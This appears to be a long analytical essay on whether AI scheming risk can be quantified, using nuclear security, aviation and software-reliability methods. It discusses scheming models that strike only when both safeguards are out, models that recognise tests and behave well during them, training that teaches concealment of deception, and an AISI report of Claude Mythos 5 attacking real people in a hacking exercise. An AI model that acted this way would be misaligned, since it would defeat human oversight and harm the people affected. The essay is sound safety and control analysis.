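When the NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, it left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring the risk. In a 2001 paper, NRC staff still listed sabotage among the subjects the goals did not address.

A citizens' group challenged this approach in court after the NRC licensed the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), the majority accepted that existing methods could not meaningfully measure the risk of sabotage, so the NRC could leave it out of the plant's environmental review. One judge dissented, arguing that the agency may not ignore a risk simply because it cannot quantify it, and that it had not shown that no method existed. But the court ruled against the NRC on severe accidents, finding that it should have considered design changes that would make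 them less harmful.

Plants still have to defend against sabotage. Since 1979, the NRC's regulations have included a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a plant must be able to withstand. Plants must defend against this threat with "high assurance". The current text, *Purpose and scope* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and have help from a knowledgeable insider. It also lists vehicle bombs, cyber attacks and an internal threat. It doesn't assign a probability to any of these. The plant's owner has to assume that the attack will come and show that the defences would work.

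Each owner writes a defence plan for its own site, and the NRC reviews it. The NRC also runs force-on-force inspections, in which mock attackers test the guards. The agency has revised its description of the threat as threats have changed, and after September 2001 it added suicide attacks, coordinated groups and cyber attacks. But a plant that complies has shown only that it can withstand the attackers the NRC described. Congress asked the NRC to consider air attacks, but the current description does not include them.

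The agency kept this approach in its newer licensing rules, which also refer to a design basis threat (eCFR). In June, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing several detailed security rules with performance standards focused on "credible risks", but it gave no probability of attack. The proposed rule is meant to reduce the burden on owners while providing reasonable assurance of security. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists is unconvinced. His article *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) compares the agency's approach to the one it had just before the September 11 attacks.

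### Where scheming belongs

Scheming begins as a design error, in which training gives a model goals the developer did not intend. The error does not come from wear, and every copy of the model has it. The model's later behavior is closer to sabotage, because the model chooses when to act. In the NRC's terms, it most resembles an insider, who already has access and knows the plant. Aviation regulators exclude both software errors and sabotage from their numerical targets, and the nuclear safety goals exclude sabotage.

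This may affect the arithmetic, depending on how each kind of failure interacts with safeguards. Suppose an AI system operates the valves in a chemical plant, and either of two safeguards can stop a dangerous release. Each is out of service 1 percent of the time, independently of the other, so both are out 1 hour in 10,000.

Take a random hardware fault first. A faulty chip sends a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours on average, whether or not the safeguards are working. A release therefore happens once in 100 million hours, or about once in 11,000 years:

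1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million per hour

Numerical targets were designed for failures like chip faults. Engineers can count these faults, and adding a third safeguard like the other two would make a release 100 times rarer.

Now suppose the chip is sound, but the developers forgot to specify that two valves must never open together when a tank is full. Every copy of the system will have the same error. If the tank is full at the wrong moment once in 10,000 hours, the release rate is the same as before. But engineers can calculate that rate only if they know about the error, in which case they would correct it in every copy instead. For errors nobody has found, they would have to guess both how likely such an error is and how often something would trigger it.

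The last case is a model that is trying to cause a release and acts only when it expects to succeed. If it can detect when both safeguards are out of service, it waits until then, and the release comes after about 10,000 hours, or 14 months. The safeguards are as reliable as before, but the earlier multiplication gives the wrong answer because the dangerous command no longer arrives at a random time. A third safeguard would extend the average wait to about 114 years, provided that the model could not interfere with it. If the model could not detect when the safeguards were out, it might never act, and the original calculation would overstate the risk. The failure rate depends on the model's goals and beliefs, and further training could change both.

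A designer who assumed the worst about the model would not need that rate. The plant could lock the valves shut whenever either safeguard was out of service, to remove the opportunity. The design basis threat works similarly. For AI, a regulator would assume that a model was scheming, specify what it could do, and ask the developer to show that the safeguards would hold. AI safety researchers call a similar approach AI control. The FAA's rule on single failures also assumes that the failure has happened.

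This approach applies less well to AI than to nuclear security, because human attackers' abilities change slowly, while a new AI model may be able to do things that the regulators who wrote the threat description never considered. The former ExxonMobil engineer writing for MIRI mostly doubts that people could contain a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) once it existed. If the engineer is right, no safeguards would pass the test for such a model, and the regulator would have to forbid it.

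### What a probability could still do

Supporters of numerical targets can reply that a probability can express a degree of belief as well as a frequency, and that people can have degrees of belief about deliberate or one-off events. Carlsmith's 25 percent estimate for scheming is an example. Rushby applies the same idea to software. An assessor might be 99.9 percent confident that a program contains no errors, and believe that a program with errors would fail at most once in 10,000 hours. Multiplying the 1 in 1,000 chance of errors by that rate gives at most a 1 in 10 million chance of failure per hour.

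Analysts with the same records of valve failures will reach similar estimates, but two experts on scheming can read the same papers and disagree about whether its probability is 1 percent or 50 percent. Observing how a single model behaves would not show which expert was right.

Nuclear risk assessments contain a good deal of expert judgement. The Federal Register (1995) describes a 1991 study in which the NRC applied improved risk assessment methods to five plants. The study relied on panels of experts for questions that data could not settle, such as how a containment building would behave in a meltdown. Nuclear analysts also estimate the probability of operator errors. The FAA does not accept such estimates in certification, but when it assessed the 737 MAX in service, it assumed that 99 in 100 crews would react correctly.

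So regulators have not drawn a fixed line between failures that people can quantify and failures they can't. But in a nuclear assessment, judgement fills the gaps between components with service records, whereas for scheming it would have to supply nearly all the estimates. An earlier example multiplied three illustrative probabilities to get a 1 in a million chance that a training run leads to catastrophe through scheming. If each of the three could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could lie between 1 in a billion and 1 in 1,000.

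A rough estimate can be enough to decide whether to stop. The engineer in the MIRI essay explains that industrial risk assessors often round probabilities to the nearest factor of ten and weigh them against the severity of the harm. Managers of a well-run refinery routinely accept, at most, very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission. The engineer puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5 to 10 percent, based on a survey of AI experts, and concludes that a mature industry would halt work at once.

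The engineer also cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb. Some scientists feared that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and Compton decided to leave the project if the chance was higher than 3 in a million. The physicists had no accident record, but they understood the relevant laws well enough to calculate the answer, which nobody can do for an AI model's goals. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and huge investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. Together, these would lower a 5 percent risk to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000, which is 17 to 170 times Compton's limit.

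Rough numbers are much less useful for showing that a model is safe enough. The worked budget allowed each frontier run a 1 in 300,000 chance of catastrophe, and a developer whose estimate ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000 could not tell whether its run met that limit. When manufacturers cannot validate a critical assumption, the FAA tells them to make the analysis or the design more conservative, or to show that the uncertainty does not affect the conclusion. A developer that followed this advice would have to use a figure near 1 in 1,000, which would put its run over the limit.

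### The debate over high-reliability engineering

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that AI would be safe if developers adopted the safety practices common in other engineering professions, and called refusing to do so a very dumb mistake. In 2022, Achiam urged researchers to "actually write a damn specification", with hundreds of pages on how AI should behave in different applications and how much error would be acceptable.

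*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is a reply by an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly anything a person can.) Colleagues there built devices such as guidance systems for nuclear missiles. They knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions, and they had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts, including how likely each part was to fail and what would happen if it did. They took detailed measurements when testing each device, because a mismatch with the predictions could reveal something they had overlooked. One of their components worked the first time it entered the sun's outer atmosphere, where no one could have tested it beforehand.

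Failure probabilities are only one part of this method, and they depend on the other parts, including a specification of what the system must do. An engineer can specify that a sensor must report a measurement every few milliseconds with noise below a set limit. But suppose a company wants an AI that can found and run a business as successfully as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run its cloud computing business, which did not yet exist. Much of the value of such an AI would come from doing things that nobody had thought to specify.

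Developers could instead specify what the AI must not do, such as break the law. The essay argues that a capable AI that followed only the letter of the rules would find loopholes, however long the list was, while one that reliably followed their spirit would need only a single rule against doing bad things. Nobody knows how to build an AI that follows either the letter or the spirit of rules and be as confident in it as engineers are in a bridge. The researcher still thinks AI needs an equivalent of high-reliability engineering, perhaps with a specification of the AI's motives, because there will be no second try if the first AIs able to seize power permanently behave badly.

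Commenters on the essay disagreed about how much could be done now. One pointed out that AI companies already write large specifications for their chatbots, covering medical advice and many other situations, and that the specifications grow as the models improve. Another wanted engineers to aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of hacks 99.99 percent of the time. The researcher replied that a car can be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. Engineers would need to understand the car well enough to predict its behavior in the rain, because more laps of the track would not help.

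A third commenter suggested treating a data centre full of AIs as a reliable system built from unreliable parts, so that the 99.9 percent with acceptable goals could keep the rest in check. That would work only if the AIs did not share a flaw. The MIRI essay raises another difficulty, based on reliability engineers' distinction between evident failures, such as a flat tyre, and hidden ones, such as a flat spare that nobody notices until they need it. Evident failures are usually easier to fix because people can see them. But if developers train a model to pass tests for deception, they may teach it to conceal deception better, turning an evident failure into a hidden one.

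Another comment described an approach from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that requires less than a full specification. Engineers list the outcomes that must never happen and the system states in which they could happen. If lightning must never strike a device, the design must keep the device indoors during thunderstorms, and nobody needs to estimate the chance of a strike. Locking the valves whenever a safeguard is out of service follows the same logic. For an AI that can invent new technologies, though, engineers would have to list dangerous states that nobody has yet imagined.

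## Whether a very low failure rate can be shown

A regulator that sets a limit for each training run also needs evidence that the run meets it. The most direct evidence is a series of trials without a failure, and a short calculation gives the strength of that evidence.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose each trial fails with the same probability, *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* trials succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were so high that this chance fell below 5 percent, a clean record would be surprising, and statisticians would rule out that value of *p* with 95 percent confidence. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies:

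(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. If none of 3,000 patients has the side effect, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that the risk is that low, because that probability would also depend on what people had reason to believe before the trial.

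The table applies the rule to limits from earlier sections. It assumes 15 frontier training runs a year and the 417 reactors that the IAEA (2026) listed as operating in July.

| Claim | Clean record needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 training runs | 300 runs | 20 years |
| Fewer than 1 in 300,000 training runs | 900,000 runs | 60,000 years |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | 30,000 reactor-years | 72 years |
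| Fewer than 1 in 1 billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years for one aircraft flying non-stop |

Even a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, the number the FAA assumed for the 737 MAX, would take about 208 years to fly the required 3 billion hours if each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

If a society will accept a 1 percent chance of a failure over the life of a fleet, the limit for each unit is 0.01 divided by the number of units. Showing that this limit is met takes 3 divided by the limit in failure-free trials, or 300 times the number of units. Before carrying out the training runs they intend, developers would need to complete 300 times as many without a failure.

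A run also counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. If tests catch half of all scheming models, 300 runs with no detections show that the rate is below 2 percent, rather than below 1 percent. If tests catch only one in ten, the upper limit on the rate is 10 percent.

### Why testing falls short for software

In 1993 two pairs of researchers explained why software engineers could not avoid this arithmetic. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure with a single copy, 114,000 years with 10 copies, and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than 10 copies.

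Debugging a program until its failure rate meets the target could take far too long. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after programmers removed the first bug to 0.08 percent after they removed the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would meet the target after programmers removed 23 bugs. The 23rd would be so rare that testers would wait about 340,000 years for it to appear.

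Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the average time to the next failure became 3.7 times longer, but the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long period without failures can show that it did not. AI developers face the same problems when they retrain a model after catching it misbehaving.

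Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output, but the versions can't be assumed to fail independently. If they did, and each failed once in a million executions, two would fail together about 3 times in a trillion executions. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never communicate will make mistakes on the same ones.

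Tests can easily miss this dependence. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would estimate a rate of 3 failures in 10 billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

The one exception is a system that receives inputs much less often than testers can supply them. If it receives one input a month and testers can check ten a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Flight controls do not qualify, because they process ten or more inputs a second in normal use. Short answers from a language model might, since testers can run many copies at once, although judging whether each answer is acceptable may take longer than producing it. Training runs do not qualify because each is a single trial, and a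 large one can take months.

### What prior evidence adds

People rarely start from complete ignorance, so Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much other knowledge could help. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor begins with a probability for each possible failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. For an assessor with no useful prior knowledge, the chance that a system with *t* clean hours behind it survives another *s* hours is:

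*t*/(*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of running another 1,000 without one is therefore 50 percent, and the chance of running another million is about 1 in 1,000.

A developer might point instead to its successful earlier products. If a method has produced *n* good products and no bad ones, and the assessor had no opinion about it beforehand, the chance that the next one is good is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 well-behaved models, the next would still have a 1 in 22 chance of not being well-behaved. Even this estimate assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. AI companies change their models' capabilities and training with nearly every release.

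Later researchers developed a cautious version of the Bayesian approach, mainly for self-driving cars. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses the average human driver as a benchmark, with about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Under the rule of three, showing that a car meets this benchmark would require 300 million miles without a fatal accident. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes how assessors can use partial beliefs, such as 80 percent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, without assigning a probability to every other rate. They then assume the least favourable probabilities consistent with those partial beliefs.

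The approach reduces the testing needed, but not by enough. Suppose assessors are 90 percent sure that a training method never produces a dangerous schemer, and assign the other 10 percent to a rate just above the limit of 1 in 300,000 per run. To become 95 percent sure that the method meets the limit, they need about 220,000 clean runs instead of 900,000. If they had been 95 percent sure at the start, they would need no clean runs, but the case for safety would then rest entirely on their initial belief.

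### How aviation and nuclear power do without such tests

Aircraft manufacturers calculate very low failure rates from the failure rates of components instead of waiting 3 billion hours. The fault tree in the aviation section gave a total of 0.45 failures per billion flight hours, but its four components fail often enough for engineers to measure their rates.

| Component | Failure rate per hour | Clean hours that would show it |
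|---|---|---|
| Main unit | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Standby unit | 4 in 1 million | 750,000 |
| Third unit | 2 in 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Fourth unit | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would collect the 30 million hours in ten years. Confirming the total failure rate directly would take 6.7 billion hours, so engineers calculate it by multiplying the components' failure probabilities. This assumes that the components fail independently, which engineers usually cannot test at such low rates. They rely instead on the searches for shared causes described earlier, and watch the fleet in service for signs that the assumption is wrong.

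Aviation regulators require development assurance for software but do not set a failure rate for it. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that regulators were in effect demanding a very low probability of failure, then certifying software by a method that could not prove it had been achieved. Standards for other industries have the same difficulty. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

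British nuclear regulators chose to depend less on software. Under a guideline that Littlewood and Strigini cite, designers could never assume in a safety case that critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. If a plant needed a failure rate of 1 in 10 million demands, they had to add a separate safeguard that failed no more than once in 1,000 demands and did not share the software's faults. An AI developer could use the same approach by limiting what a model can do without approval from a separate system.

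Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that reliability requirements had tightened in the twenty years since their earlier paper. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit 100 times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B plant two decades earlier. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to worry more about whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct.

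Littlewood and Strigini also reported that some engineers had used their argument to defend certification without numbers, and that others thought probabilities had no place in discussions of design faults. They disagreed with both groups, because anyone who claims that one set of engineering practices is better than another is making a claim about how often the resulting systems will fail.

### Nuclear estimates and the accident record

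Nuclear power is one of the few industries where people can compare such calculated estimates with actual catastrophes. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the industry's World Nuclear Association, counts two major accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in over 18,500 reactor-years of commercial operation. This leaves out Three Mile Island, where the core was badly damaged but the harm outside the plant was small. The physicist M. V. Ramana, quoted by the campaign group WISE International in *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, counts severe accidents at five reactors, three of them at Fukushima.

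| What counts | Number | Average rate over 18,500 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl and Fukushima | 2 accidents | 1 in 9,250 |
| The same two and Three Mile Island | 3 accidents | 1 in 6,200 |
| Every damaged core at those three plants | 5 reactors | 1 in 3,700 |

A wider definition of core damage gives eight accidents in a little over 15,000 reactor-years, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. The world's reactors add about 400 reactor-years each year, so a more recent total would not change these rates much.

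All of these rates are higher than the benchmark of 1 in 10,000, but three accidents are too few to show that the fleet missed it. If every reactor had exactly met the benchmark, the expected number of accidents would have been 1.85, and the chance of three or more would have been 28 percent. The same calculation gives a 4 percent chance of five or more damaged reactors, but it treats the three meltdowns at Fukushima as independent, when one tsunami caused them all.

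The record does rule out a much lower average. At 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents would have been only about 1 in 1,100. Manufacturers nevertheless give far lower estimates for newer designs. Areva estimated one core damage accident in 1.6 million years for each of its EPR reactors, and Westinghouse estimated about one in 2 million years for its AP1000. Ramana calls such estimates misleading and cites a 2003 MIT study's advice to keep the historical record in mind because the methods and data are uncertain.

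The manufacturers' defenders can fairly object to applying the old average to a new reactor, because the record is mostly about older reactors, including a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building. Operators have also learned from accidents, and the rate of reported incidents and accidents fell from about 1 in 100 reactor-years in 1963 to 1 in 250 in 2010. None of this confirms the new estimate, though. Showing a rate of 1 in 2 million with the rule of three would take 6 million reactor-years without a failure, or 14,000 years with today's number of reactors.

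Researchers also disagree about what the record implies about future accidents. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) estimates a 50 percent chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, assuming 388 reactors. That is a rate of one such event per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years. The paper also finds that accidents have become less frequent but more severe, so their total cost may not fall even if their number does.

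Japanese utilities now report core damage frequencies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 for their plants, according to Zheng and colleagues. For some earthquakes and tsunamis, the estimates are as low as 1 in 10 billion per reactor-year, or once in more than twice the age of the Earth for a single reactor. Japan's regulator mostly comments on these assessments instead of verifying them independently. Zheng and colleagues fear that a strict target of 1 in a million would make the estimates less reliable, because operators might shape them to meet the target, perhaps without realising it. An AI developer that had to report a risk below 1 in 300,000 before releasing a profitable model would have the same incentive, and far fewer components with measured failure rates to constrain its estimate.

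### Estimating rare AI failures from small samples

AI researchers have tried to estimate the probability of failures too rare to observe directly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) covers very small language models and outputs with probabilities between roughly 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. One method searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then gives each occurrence less weight to correct for the search. If the chosen inputs are 1,000 times more common in the test than in normal use, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. Another method fits a curve to the model's internal scores and extrapolates to the rare cases. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and the search method did best. But the researchers knew exactly how often each input would occur, and no developer knows that for a model in public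 use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied larger models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the probability, however small, that each test query would produce a harmful response, and measured how the highest probability rose as they added queries. If the riskiest of 100 queries produces a harmful response once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 100,000, a forecaster can extend the trend to a much larger number of queries. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, and covered behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. This helps a company about to release a chatbot a great deal. It does not reduce the number of training runs needed to show a low failure rate across runs, because all the queries go to one model.

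Pai shows how a reliable system can include an unreliable model. In his example, an aircraft's camera system may miss no more than 2 no-entry signs in 10,000. The system takes 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the model recognises it in at least six. If the model has an independent 10 percent chance of missing each image, it will miss seven or more of the 12 only about 5 times in 100,000, which is within the limit. Pai calculates that a developer would need 26,393 independent samples to check the model's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points.

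But the 12 images are not independent, since glare that hides a sign in one will probably hide it in the next. If the model always missed either all 12 or none, it would miss 10 percent of signs, 500 times the limit. Pai argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirement but not for verifying that the system meets it. The final tests must use realistic, correlated images.

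*Bounding the Black Box*, by Natan Levy and Gadi Perl, proposes a certificate for AI systems in general. A regulator would set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to cover. The developer would then make many small random changes to each test input and record the model's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If those scores followed a bell curve, the developer could estimate from the curve how often the model would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the test. The developer would then average the results over many inputs and add a margin for sampling error.

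In tests on networks of about 300 artificial neurons, the estimates were within 1 percent of the exact answer. For language models, random typing errors often produced scores that did not fit a bell curve, which invalidates the formal guarantee. The estimates were still close. In one example, the estimated robustness was 94.44 percent and the true figure was 94.61 percent. But that is a failure rate of more than 5 percent, and a curve that fits well at that rate could be badly wrong at one in a billion.

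The paper uses a limit of one in a billion per hour in its example of an automatic braking system, which has not yet been tried on a real vehicle. It proposes calculating the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any distribution but is very cautious. For a margin of one in a billion with 99 percent confidence, a developer would need about 2.3 billion billion samples, which would take 73,000 years at a million images a second. The rule of three, adjusted to 99 percent confidence, needs only 4.6 billion samples without a failure. The certificate could be useful for modest limits, such as 1 in 100, on a narrow task. It does not cover deliberate attacks, and it no longer holds if the inputs in use differ from those in the test.

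### When a model recognises the test

All of these methods depend on tests that represent actual use. A self-driving car's software doesn't drive more carefully because it is being tested, but driving conditions can change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes how assessors could use a clean record from autumn and winter to support a claim about spring and summer. They would first have to state how confident they were that the new season was no more dangerous, which they could base on how often hazardous situations occur in each.

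A scheming model might do exactly that. Suppose it recognises a fraction *r* of tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests provide any evidence, so *n* clean tests limit its failure rate in use to:

3/((1 − *r*) × *n*)

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03 percent if the model recognises none of them as tests, 0.3 percent if it recognises 90 percent, and 3 percent if it recognises 99 percent. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit. More tests lower the limit only if the model cannot recognise them, and the formula still assumes that the unrecognised tests resemble the situations in which the model would do harm.

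Researchers can measure to some extent whether models recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Across random pairs of one test and one real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. That model is now old, and asking directly may make a model suspect a test when it otherwise would not. A model could also hide what it had noticed.

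The UK AI Security Institute ran into this problem when it investigated the hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations. In the replays it reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could mean that the newer models behave better or that they are better at spotting tests.

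Suppose, as an invented example, that a model attacks in 5 of 100 replays, so its measured rate is 5 percent. If it said in 60 of the replays that it was being tested, and all five attacks came in the other 40, its rate among apparently unrecognised tests is 12.5 percent. Either figure could differ from the rate in real use, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour.

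Recognizing a test could also make a model look worse than it is, since a model that believes nothing is real may see no reason to hold back. To check for something like this, the institute told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, and the attack rate did not fall. This is evidence against the idea that the model attacked because it thought it was harming nobody, though it may not have believed what it was told.

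### What could take the place of component data

For scheming, the equivalent of aircraft components would be the steps between training and catastrophe, which researchers could in principle test separately.

| Step | Possible test | Result of 300 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces a hidden goal | Repeat small training runs | Below 1% |
| An audit misses the goal | Plant hidden goals for auditors to find | Below 1% |
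| Safeguards fail to stop the model | Instruct models to attack the safeguards | Below 1% |

Multiplied together, these limits give a chance of catastrophe below 1 in a million per run, which would meet the worked budget's limit of 1 in 300,000. The developer would need 900 trials instead of the 3 million that a direct test of the same rate would take. (The confidence that all three limits hold would be about 86 percent, not 95.)

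The weak point is again the assumption that the steps fail independently. A model capable enough to deceive auditors is probably also better than average at defeating safeguards, so the second and third steps would tend to fail together. A goal that researchers plant may also be easier to find than one that develops on its own. The hardest assumption to check would be that 300 clean small runs are evidence about a much larger one.

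Researchers have begun work on the individual steps. For example, they can check the predictions about fine-tunes in *Alignment Forecasting* by carrying out the training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, failed. Repeating the exercise with hundreds of models could establish how often auditors would miss hidden objectives, which a single case cannot do.

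Some of the successful teams used interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. This is the most promising substitute for component data, because it might reveal a hidden goal even if the model behaves perfectly in every test. Researchers can already connect some patterns of activity with particular concepts. But they cannot yet fully explain how a large model works, so a model could have a hidden goal even if they find no sign of one. To estimate the probability of a hidden goal after finding no sign of one, they would need to know how often their tools miss the kind of goal they fear.

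Developers could also gather evidence by releasing a model gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving cars, in which a company starts with limited use and expands as the failure-free record grows. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a company with no other evidence could add only about 1 percent to its total exposure at each stage if it wanted to keep the chance of failure in that stage to 1 percent. Doubling the exposure would take about 70 such stages, and the chance of at least one failure during them would be about 50 percent. A car company can accept that risk if an early failure means one accident and a recall, but nobody could recall a model that had taken control permanently.
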